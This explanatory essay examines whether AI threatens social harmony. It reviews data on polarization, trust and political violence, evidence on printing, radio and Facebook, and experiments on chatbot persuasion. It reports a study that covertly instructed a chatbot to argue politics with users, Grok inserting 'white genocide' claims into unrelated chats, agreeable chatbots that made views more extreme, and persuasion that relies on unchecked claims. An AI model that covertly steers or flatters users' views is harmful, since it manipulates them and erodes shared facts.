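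That is evidence against the internet causing most of the rise, but the internet may still have contributed. A retired person who never goes online may watch television presenters who take their stories from social media. Comparing age groups can't detect such indirect effects, and experiments that change what people see online test the direct effects better.

### V-Dem's experts

Few countries have decades of thermometer surveys. For the rest, the main source is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to score their country each year, typically with five or more experts answering each question. According to Our World in Data's *Political polarization score (central estimate)* (2026), V-Dem asks them whether society has split into hostile political camps. A score of 0 means that supporters of opposing camps are generally friendly to one another at work, in clubs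 and at family gatherings. A score of 2 means they are as likely to be hostile as friendly, and 4 means they are generally hostile. A statistical model converts the experts' answers to a continuous scale. The series runs from 1900 to 2025.

This question comes closer to measuring harmony than a party rating does, because it is about how people treat one another. But the answers are experts' impressions, and a political scientist scoring 2025 after living through a year of alarming headlines may judge differently from a historian scoring 1930 from the written record alone.

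High scores do seem to be a bad sign. In *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (2022), the political scientists Jennifer McCoy and Benjamin Press used V-Dem's scale to find 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy became severely polarized. The country's democratic rating later fell in half of them. Some of those governments may already have been attacking democracy and polarized the public in the process, so the count doesn't prove that polarization caused the declines.

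V-Dem also scores deliberation, meaning whether leaders justify their decisions with public reasoning and respect their opponents' arguments. The score doesn't measure voters' feelings. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that deliberation had become substantially worse in 26 countries and better in 11 between 2015 and 2025. Between 1990 and 2000, it had improved in 41 and worsened in nine. Chatbots were in wide use for only about three of the ten years to 2025, so they can't have caused the whole decline, but comparing only 2015 and 2025 doesn't show how much of it came after 2022.

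### Trust in government and in other people

Since 1958, American pollsters have asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In the Pew Research Center's series, 73% said "just about always" or "most of the time" in 1958, and 77% did in 1964. By 1980, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, the share had fallen below 30%. It rose in the 1980s and again, briefly, after the attacks of September 2001, but was about 20% in 2022 and 17% in 2025.

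Americans' trust in their government fell by about fifty percentage points between 1964 and 1980, before most of them had seen a personal computer. It has fallen three points since chatbots arrived, which is within its usual year-to-year variation. Trust is also now so low that it has little room left to fall, so this measure would be poor at detecting further harm.

Other democracies have had a milder version of this decline. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries and found that people in democracies had lost faith in politicians more than in the state as a whole. Between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points, while trust in the police rose by about thirteen.

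Researchers measure trust in other people with a standard question about whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful. In the US General Social Survey, 46% of Americans said most people can be trusted in 1972, and 34% said so in 2018. Pew found 34% again in 2023 and 2024, so trust did not visibly change in the first years of chatbots.

The differences between countries are far larger. In the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round, more than 70% of Danes and Norwegians said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% of Brazilians, Colombians and Peruvians. *Danish Exceptionalism* (2014), by the political scientists Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen, reports that the Danish share rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009.

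### Political violence now and in the 1970s

Dislike and distrust do not always lead to violence, so violence needs its own baseline. The historian Peter Turchin counted American riots, lynchings, assassinations and terrorist attacks from 1780 to 2010 and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. For the most recent peak, the journalist Bryan Burrough's *Days of Rage* (2015) cites FBI figures of more than 2,500 bombings in the United States during eighteen months of 1971 and 1972, or nearly five a day. Most of the bombs killed nobody. Riots were deadlier, and the one in Detroit in 1967 killed 43 people.

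Parts of western Europe were worse. In Italy, the Red Brigades murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978, and a bomb at Bologna's railway station killed 85 people in 1980. In Northern Ireland, the conflict between republicans, loyalists and the British state killed about 480 people in 1972 alone. In a population of about 1.5 million, that is roughly 32 deaths per 100,000, or ten times the worldwide rate for organized violence in 2025.

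Rich democracies have nothing on that scale today, but political violence in them has been rising. *How to Prevent Political Violence*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, lists the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024, and a spike in violence against local candidates in France and Germany. In 2025, gunmen killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the activist Charlie Kirk. The US Capitol Police investigated 3,939 threats and other worrying communications aimed at Congress in 2017, 9,625 in 2021 and 14,938 in 2025. The number more than doubled before chatbots, dipped in 2022, and by 2025 was about 55% higher than in 2021. Threats are easy to send and have become easier to report, which may explain part of the increase.

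*Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) introduced a category for deadly unrest at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The category covers protests in which loosely organized civilians challenge a state over who governs or who controls territory, with at least 25 casualties in a year. Uppsala University's 2026 annual article on organized violence treated violent protest as a separate category, so the 244,600 people killed in organized violence in 2025 do not include those deaths.

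The deaths around Tanzania's October 2025 election fall into more than one category. The government barred the main opposition party and claimed 97.66% of the vote. Crowds protested in several cities, mostly peacefully, and security forces attacked them. UCDP's *Government of Tanzania* attributes at least 1,000 deaths to one-sided violence by the government, including executions by forces patrolling the streets to enforce a curfew. It records another 360 deaths in violent protests. Opposition parties and some campaign groups give unverified tolls of between 3,500 and 10,000. Even by the lowest count, the state killed far more people in a few days than bombers and rioters in the United States did in the early 1970s.

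Ordinary rioting is also increasing. ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) reviewed more than a million protests and riots from about six years and classed 11.3% as riots. Both had risen steadily. Riots peaked around contested votes, and 14.7% of protests over electricity, water, fuel and roads turned violent. Six years of data is too little to compare with the 1970s, and about two fifths of it predates chatbots. Attacks on local officials have not risen steadily. ACLED's *Violence targeting local officials* (2026) counts at least 13,900 incidents in five years, with slightly fewer in 2025 than in 2024.

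### What divides people without AI

Boxell and colleagues estimated how fast eight factors that researchers have blamed for polarization had changed in each of the twelve countries. For each factor, they ranked the countries by that change and checked whether the order matched their ranking by the trend in polarization.

Party sorting is the usual explanation for rising polarization in the United States. In the 1950s the Democratic Party contained both northern liberals and southern segregationists, so knowing someone's party revealed little about their views. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, conservatives gathered in the Republican Party and liberals in the Democratic Party. In *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), the political scientist Lilliana Mason argues that race and religion then also lined up with party, so losing an election came to feel like a defeat for a person's whole identity.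 Across the twelve countries, polarization tended to rise more where parties had sorted by ideology, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Boxell and colleagues had no comparable data on sorting by race or religion, which Mason thinks matters most.

The evidence linking inequality to polarization is mixed. Boxell and colleagues found no sign that polarization grew faster where inequality grew faster. But Gidron, Adams and Horne, in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (2020), found that people in twenty Western democracies disliked opposing parties more where inequality and unemployment were high. The first study compares trends over forty years and the second mostly compares levels since the 1990s, so they could both be right. A country might have been unequal and polarized for generations without either getting worse. Inequality between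 men and women may matter for violence in particular. Bäckström (2022), in *New data on violent political protest in UCDP*, quotes one of the researchers behind Uppsala's protest data as saying that violent protest is more likely where this inequality is greater.

The link between ethnic or religious diversity and social division depends on the kind of division. Polarization tended to grow faster where the nonwhite share of the population grew faster, though this link fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no such link with the share of people born abroad. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020) reviewed 87 studies of diversity and trust and found that people in more diverse places trust one another a little less. The risk of civil war seems to depend much more on whether groups are excluded from power than on diversity itself. The political scientists James Fearon and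 David Laitin found in 2003 that, among countries of similar income, diverse ones were no more likely to have civil wars. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, found that groups shut out of government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power.

This points towards the behaviour of political leaders, which has the best evidence of the four. Of the eight factors, only polarization among politicians had a trend that clearly matched the trend among voters. For a single factor, chance alone would produce so close a match 1.1% of the time, but with eight unrelated factors there is about a one in twelve chance that at least one would match that closely. Hostile voters may also choose hostile politicians, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledge. They add that some of the American change, such as the realignment of the South, seems to have begun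 with politicians' strategies.

Studies of violence are more convincing about leaders because they show the choices leaders make. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson showed that Indian state governments stopped riots between Hindus and Muslims when they needed Muslim votes, and were more likely to let riots continue when they did not. The police forces were much the same in both cases. ACLED's finding that riots cluster around contested votes fits this pattern, as does the case of Tanzania.

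In an earlier draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues judged that causes distinctive to the United States, such as racial division and partisan cable news, fitted the pattern better than causes found everywhere, such as the internet and inequality. The final version is more cautious, as it has to be with only twelve countries. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which reached all these countries at almost the same time. If polarization keeps rising in some and falling in others, chatbots can't be the main reason for the difference.

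### Were societies ever harmonious?

People who play down the danger from AI often say that societies have never been harmonious, and they would be right if harmony meant agreement. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 1,452 mass movements against governments between 1789 and 2019, about six a year. There has been bloodshed in free countries too. *Political violence in democracies* (Ruggeri, Daxecker and Prasad, 2025) concludes that democracy "was never quite as peaceful as it may have seemed".

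But if harmony means peace and trust, some societies have come close to it. Sweden has not fought a war since 1814. Switzerland's last civil war, in 1847, lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. Thermometer ratings show that the Swiss grew to dislike one another's parties almost as fast as Americans did, yet they have not taken up arms over it. Neither country is free of violence, and Sweden has had gang shootings in recent years. But a definition of harmony that ruled out all disagreement would be useless, because it could not distinguish either country from Sudan.

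Quiet can also be misleading, as in Galtung's image of a compressed mattress spring. Before October 2025, Tanzania had a reputation as an island of peace in a violent region. But its government had shot opposition protesters in 2001 and killed opponents around the 2020 election. Anyone who looked only at the calm years in between would have missed how much that calm depended on fear.

Trust and civil peace therefore vary enormously, and they can change within a generation, as they did in Denmark. If a technology weakened trust, Denmark would have far more to lose than a country where nine people in ten already say that one can't be too careful. The fact that people have always quarrelled would not make that loss less serious.

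## What did earlier technologies do to divided societies?

Printing, radio and social media all spread through societies that were already divided, so simple before-and-after comparisons are as unreliable for them as for AI. Researchers therefore look for cases where some places had better access than others for reasons unrelated to how hostile people there were. For example, a hill may block a radio signal, or a network fault may cut a town off from Facebook for a day. If hostility differs between the places with and without access, the technology is probably the reason.

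### Printing, the Reformation and witch trials

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* reports that presses reached more than two hundred European cities within a few decades. Martin Luther, whose protest against the Catholic Church began the Reformation in 1517, called printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace".

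Rubin (2014) estimated in *Printing and Protestants* that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities with presses were also richer and more literate than most, and might have turned Protestant anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. Because printing spread from Mainz, nearby cities tended to get presses sooner, whatever their wealth or piety.

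The method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone, which is doubtful. Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where many princes and self-governing cities were strong enough to choose their own religion, so leaving the Catholic Church may have been easier for a city near Mainz whether or not it had a press. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Venice and Paris, two of the largest printing centres in Europe, also stayed Catholic, so presses seem to have helped Luther most where rulers allowed it.

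After the Reformation began, Catholics and Protestants fought each other for more than a century, although becoming Protestant was not itself violence. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 as one of these conflicts, killed several million people, mostly through hunger and disease. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of those deaths were due to printing.

The link between printed books and killing is more direct in the case of witch trials. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but large-scale persecution began only after the press arrived. Between 1450 and 1750, courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. In his 1487 manual *Malleus Maleficarum*, the friar Heinrich Kramer described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told magistrates how to interrogate and convict them, with torture if necessary. Printers in nine cities had issued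 28 editions by 1650.

In a sample of 553 central European towns and cities, about a quarter held at least one trial. The odds that a city would hold its first trial in a given year were about 30% higher when printers had issued roughly three editions in the previous ten years than when they had issued one. But the number of recent editions in a given year is the same for every city, so this result could reflect anything else that was changing across Europe at the time. Cities closer to the printers were no more likely to begin trials, though that may only be because books were easily carried over long distances.

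Local government made a larger difference. Free and imperial cities, which largely ran their own affairs, had almost six times the odds of starting trials as other cities. Members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, had less than a fifth of the odds of non-members, though they also lay farther from the places that printed the manual. Opponents of the trials used the press too, including the physician Johann Weyer in 1563 and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee in 1631.

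### Radio for and against the Nazis

German radio went from excluding the Nazis to promoting them within a few years, which makes it an unusually good test of whether a medium or its message causes harm. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, introduced political news that favoured the government and kept Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took control of the stations and had five weeks of favourable broadcasts before the next election.

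Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, predicted each locality's radio signal strength from the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. In September 1930, when the broadcasts favoured the government, the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, compared with an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The same network therefore lowered the Nazi vote by about four percentage points in 1930 and raised it by about three in 1933.

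Neither effect was large compared with the other things happening at the time. As the Depression took hold, the Nazi share of the vote grew sevenfold between 1928 and 1930, from 2.6%, despite hostile radio broadcasts. Radio accounts for about a quarter of the party's gains between November 1932 and March 1933. During that campaign, the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. Some historians think that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, exaggerated the power of his own broadcasts and that later writers believed him. The estimates support a mild version of that view, in which radio helped the Nazis but did not cause their rise.

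### How much of the Rwandan genocide came from the radio?

In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority founded the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. It called members of the Tutsi minority cockroaches, and during the genocide of 1994 it encouraged listeners to kill them. An international tribunal later convicted its founders. RTLM became the standard example of media causing mass murder, but researchers disagree about how much of the killing it caused.

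Rwanda is so hilly that one village could pick up the radio station RTLM while the next could not. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with better and worse reception, using the number of people later prosecuted in each to measure participation in the genocide. It estimated that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of all participants. Of these, 22,000 were militia members, leaving about 29,000 who acted outside organized groups.

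| Type of participant | Number prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia members and accomplices | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Other individuals | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

RTLM may have caused more than 10% of the deaths, because the militias probably did most of the killing. Only 6,000 of the 22,000 militia members joined because their own village could receive the station. The other 16,000 joined because people in neighbouring villages could hear it, which suggests that a few listeners recruited many others. Villages with good reception were probably not just more violent in general, since good reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

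In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus doubts that RTLM's broadcasts drove the Rwandan genocide. Most evidence suggests that the station reached only part of the country, whereas the killing was nationwide. Most of the killing also took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts in the surviving record come from mid-May or later. The evidence on timing is thin, since only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed are known to date from April.

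Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. None named radio as the main reason they took part, and about 85% of those who answered a direct question said it had not led them to join attacks. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus concluded that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by strengthening hardliners and showing who was in charge.

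These two accounts don't contradict each other. If 85% said no, 15% said yes, which is slightly more than Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%, although the numbers measure different things and killers may lie about their motives. We would also expect recruitment in person if RTLM persuaded a few militia leaders who then went looking for others. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that Straus's main claim, that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, is compatible with a measurable effect of radio.

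Gordon Danning makes a more technical objection in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE. He argues that Rwandans often listened together wherever the signal was good, so a map of reception is a poor guide to who heard the station. He also found that a statistical model predicted the violence almost as well without the reception data as with it. The first point is sound, but random errors in measuring an audience usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The second is weaker, because something that caused a tenth of the participation could easily add little to a prediction that already uses poverty, education and other local conditions.

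### Facebook, refugees and the Rohingya

The social media study closest to those on radio is about Germany, where roughly 900,000 asylum seekers arrived in 2015. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in municipalities where people used Facebook heavily than in similar places where they did not. The link disappeared during Facebook and internet outages and weakened when other news distracted people. They found no such link for posts on other subjects.

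The outages are the strongest part of this evidence, because they had nothing to do with refugees. The measure of Facebook use is weaker. Facebook doesn't publish local figures, so Müller and Schwarz estimated them partly from how many local people followed Nutella's page. They describe social media as a way for hatred to spread, and don't claim that it created the hatred.

People often cite Myanmar as a much worse case. In August 2017 the army attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. Facebook was by then most people's main way of using the internet. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run Facebook pages, some posing as fan pages for pop stars, to spread hatred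 of Muslims. According to Reuters, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. The company later admitted it had done too little. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's feed-ranking algorithms had also promoted the incitement.

Nobody has produced an estimate for Myanmar like the one for Rwanda. The government drove out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed, so it did not need Facebook to carry out an expulsion. Facebook may have made the 2017 expulsion larger or more popular, but the evidence is testimony and examples of posts, which can't show by how much.

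### Paying people to leave, and changing what they see

Experiments give better evidence of cause, because researchers can choose at random who leaves a platform or sees a different feed. But the results of these experiments conflict.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American users about $100 each to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became less polarized on policy and knew less about the news, but their dislike of the other party hardly changed. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment in France that found almost no effect on feelings towards rival parties or citizens of African descent.

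A one-week experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found the opposite effect. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran it in July 2019, around the anniversary of the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. People who left Facebook ended the week with colder feelings towards other ethnic groups than people who stayed, mainly if they lived among their own group. For them, Facebook may have been a rare source of contact with other groups, and talk at home may have been more hostile than their feeds.

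Leaving a platform cuts people off from friends and family photographs as well as politics, so other researchers have changed only the feed. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed some users the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by an algorithm. Another group saw about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization after three months. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual.

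Such experiments can also miss changes that an algorithm caused before it was switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely, for instance, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists it had introduced to them. Switching it on did not, however, make people dislike the other party more.

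An experiment that targeted hostile posts did change how much people disliked the other side. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 Americans on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a large language model to find political posts that expressed contempt for the other side, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes, and a browser extension moved those posts up or down people's feeds for a week. They removed no posts, as one of the researchers told Northeastern Global News, and about three quarters of participants noticed no change.

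People who saw fewer of these hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than a comparison group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. That comparison may overstate the effect, because they took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the effect lasted. But the experiment helps explain why the other results disagree. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, and leaving Facebook removes friendly posts along with hostile ones, so the effects can cancel out.

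Evidence from Rwanda gives another reason for caution about the studies that found no effect. Almost three quarters of RTLM's effect on the militias came through people in neighbouring villages. An experiment that changed what individual Rwandans heard and compared them with their neighbours would have missed most of that effect. If social media also works partly by stirring up a few people who then influence others, experiments on individual users will underestimate its effect.

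### The audience and the owner

The effect of German radio also depended on what listeners already believed. After 1933, Nazi broadcasts increased deportations of Jews, which often followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Adena and colleagues compared this effect across areas with different histories of antisemitism, using evidence such as attacks on Jews during the Black Death, in 1348–1350. The broadcasts had the most effect where antisemitism was long established. Where people had lived beside a sizeable Jewish community without such a history, better reception *reduced* deportations and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The propaganda may have shown these listeners what kind of government they had.

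Who controls the channel also matters, since German radio reduced the Nazi vote under one government and increased it under the next. Radio has also carried messages of reconciliation in Rwanda, where the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a drama on the subject in the 2000s. Some communities heard it for a year, while others heard a drama about health. The reconciliation drama hardly changed people's private beliefs, but it changed what they thought was normal and how willing they were to trust and to disagree openly.

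An owner's politics don't fully explain a platform's bias, though. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, but an earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that it already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Other features of an audience also matter besides its existing hostility. Yanagizawa-Drott found signs that RTLM had more influence in villages where fewer people could read. A hostile broadcaster may do more harm when its listeners have few other sources of news.

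### The argument from precedent

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated often appeal to this history. They argue that new technologies have always alarmed people, that society has survived every one of them, and that AI is another such technology and so no special threat.

It is largely true that new technologies cause alarm. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 study in which more than half of the American children examined were judged severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar worries followed about television, video games and smartphones. Orben argues that politicians respond to each panic by asking for quick answers from scientists, who start almost from nothing because they treat each technology as new. By the time the scientists have good evidence, the public is worrying about something else.

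But Orben argues that this cycle produces poor and late evidence, which does not mean that the technologies were harmless. German radio broadcasts were encouraging people to denounce their neighbours while American doctors worried about children listening to crime serials. If people panic about harmless and harmful technologies alike, their panic about AI is very little evidence of whether it is dangerous.

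Whether a society survived depends on what counts as survival, and a threat to harmony can be very serious without ending a society. Germany and Rwanda still exist, but the Weimar Republic doesn't, and the genocide killed around three quarters of the Tutsi living in Rwanda. Europe survived the invention of printing but also had more than a century of religious war. Most of this violence had other causes, and printing and radio also did a great deal of good. But if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, one radio station led roughly 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide.

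Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose that each of ten past technologies had carried a 25% chance of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%, so a perfect record over ten technologies doesn't rule out even a very high risk from each. No one seriously thinks radio was that dangerous, because we know how it works, and the survival record adds little to that knowledge.

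The historical record is also biased about disasters that would kill everyone. Anyone looking back lives in a world where none has happened, so they will find none in the record whether the technologies were safe or their ancestors were lucky. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The problem is smaller for disasters that destroy one society, because people elsewhere can record them, but histories of technology still tend to come from countries that did well.

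Alarm about new technologies may also have helped societies survive them. After 1945 the Allies rebuilt West German broadcasting as regional public stations, at a distance from the central government, because they had seen what a dictator could do with the old system. If changes like this made radio safer, its later record is evidence that precautions work.

The claim that AI is like these technologies is the hardest to judge. When a government or a company uses a chatbot to spread its views, the chatbot closely resembles radio, and the German and Rwandan evidence is relevant. But presses and feed-ranking algorithms only spread what people have written, whereas a chatbot can adapt what it writes to each reader's replies. Radio is also no precedent for a system that might pursue its own aims. The same argument would be much less comforting if the precedent were nuclear weapons instead of radio,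 since avoiding nuclear war has taken decades of treaties and deterrence, and some luck.

Chatbots also spread within months, whereas printing took decades to spread across Europe. West Germany got its new broadcasting system only after a dictatorship had used radio for twelve years. Rules for AI would have to come much sooner to help prevent the first disaster.

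## Does AI deepen social division or reduce it?

A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes, which could help it inflame a dispute or settle one. Researchers have tested both possibilities by studying how AI affects people's opinions, hostility towards opponents, trust, and agreement on basic facts. Until recently, though, most work on the subject was theoretical. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being from before 2025. Of those on social cohesion, 51% predicted mostly harm, but 64% were theoretical.

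### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether AI can change opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000. AI still shifted participants' ratings more than any group of humans did.

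| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI was also better at raising money. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

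AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A persuader therefore loses little by being wrong, which is bad for any society whose members need to agree on facts.

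Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Chatbots also persuaded people well in other experiments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chat of about six minutes before the 2024 US election moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

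### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political argument with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied chatbot use closer to ordinary life. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

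The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive index of three questions did detect a small shift. These figures count people who changed sides, so they are not on the same scale as those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured average movement on a 100-point scale.

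The covert group received much less persuasion than the open group, so the results don't show that covert persuasion doesn't work. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage it, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated shift was only about a fifth as large as the shift from an open conversation.

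The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. The covert effect looked larger among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous day, though they may also have differed from other users in different ways. If the 21-point shift faded as fast as the effects in Hackenburg's experiments, only about 3 points would remain after several months.

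The experiment shows that a chatbot's performance in a paid debate is a poor predictor of its influence in daily use. People seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for a week in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude that week were about elections or voting.

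The study leaves open what a more determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, on one issue, for people who knew they were in a study. A company could train a slant into the model itself and apply it to many subjects over several years. But larger efforts are easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed almost at once. Users found even the researchers' restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified one, and were less willing to keep using it.

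### When persuasion brings people together

Chatbots that change people's opinions can reduce division or deepen it. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 80 out of 100 and opponents rate it 20, a gap of 60 points. A chatbot that moves each side 10 points towards the other narrows the gap to 40. If equally persuasive chatbots instead agree with each side and move it 10 points further from the other, the gap grows to 80.

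The chatbot in Velez's experiment was of the first kind, since it argued against whatever each person believed. So if it worked, a technique that people fear as manipulation would have made Americans agree more about a basic income. In Hackenburg's study, 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

It is less clear whether chatbots can push people further apart. The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and the economy. The chatbots made people less confident in their views for up to three weeks, but did not detectably make them more confident. In 2025, however, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which brief conversations with agreeable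 chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. People also preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased. If people can choose their chatbot, that preference may matter more than how persuasive a chatbot that disagreed with them would be.

Hostility is harder to change than opinion. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much respect they were willing to show political opponents. The Americans who left Facebook before the 2018 midterms showed the same pattern.

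AI may reduce hostility by seeming impartial. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people read arguments against their own position. Those who believed an AI had written the arguments were more open to them and felt less animosity towards the other side. This goodwill could disappear if people learn that campaigns and governments are instructing chatbots.

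### Fake candidates, journalists and missiles

AI can also divide people by filling their news with fakes. American campaigns used it heavily in the 2026 midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 AI-made ads by May and 164 by early September. The count includes only ads that carried a disclaimer, that the press or an ad tracker had reported, or that the project's staff had spotted and confirmed. The real number is certainly higher, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

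By 11 October the project had found 220 videos, backed by $137 million in spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. But Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran one in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech that Talarico had never made.

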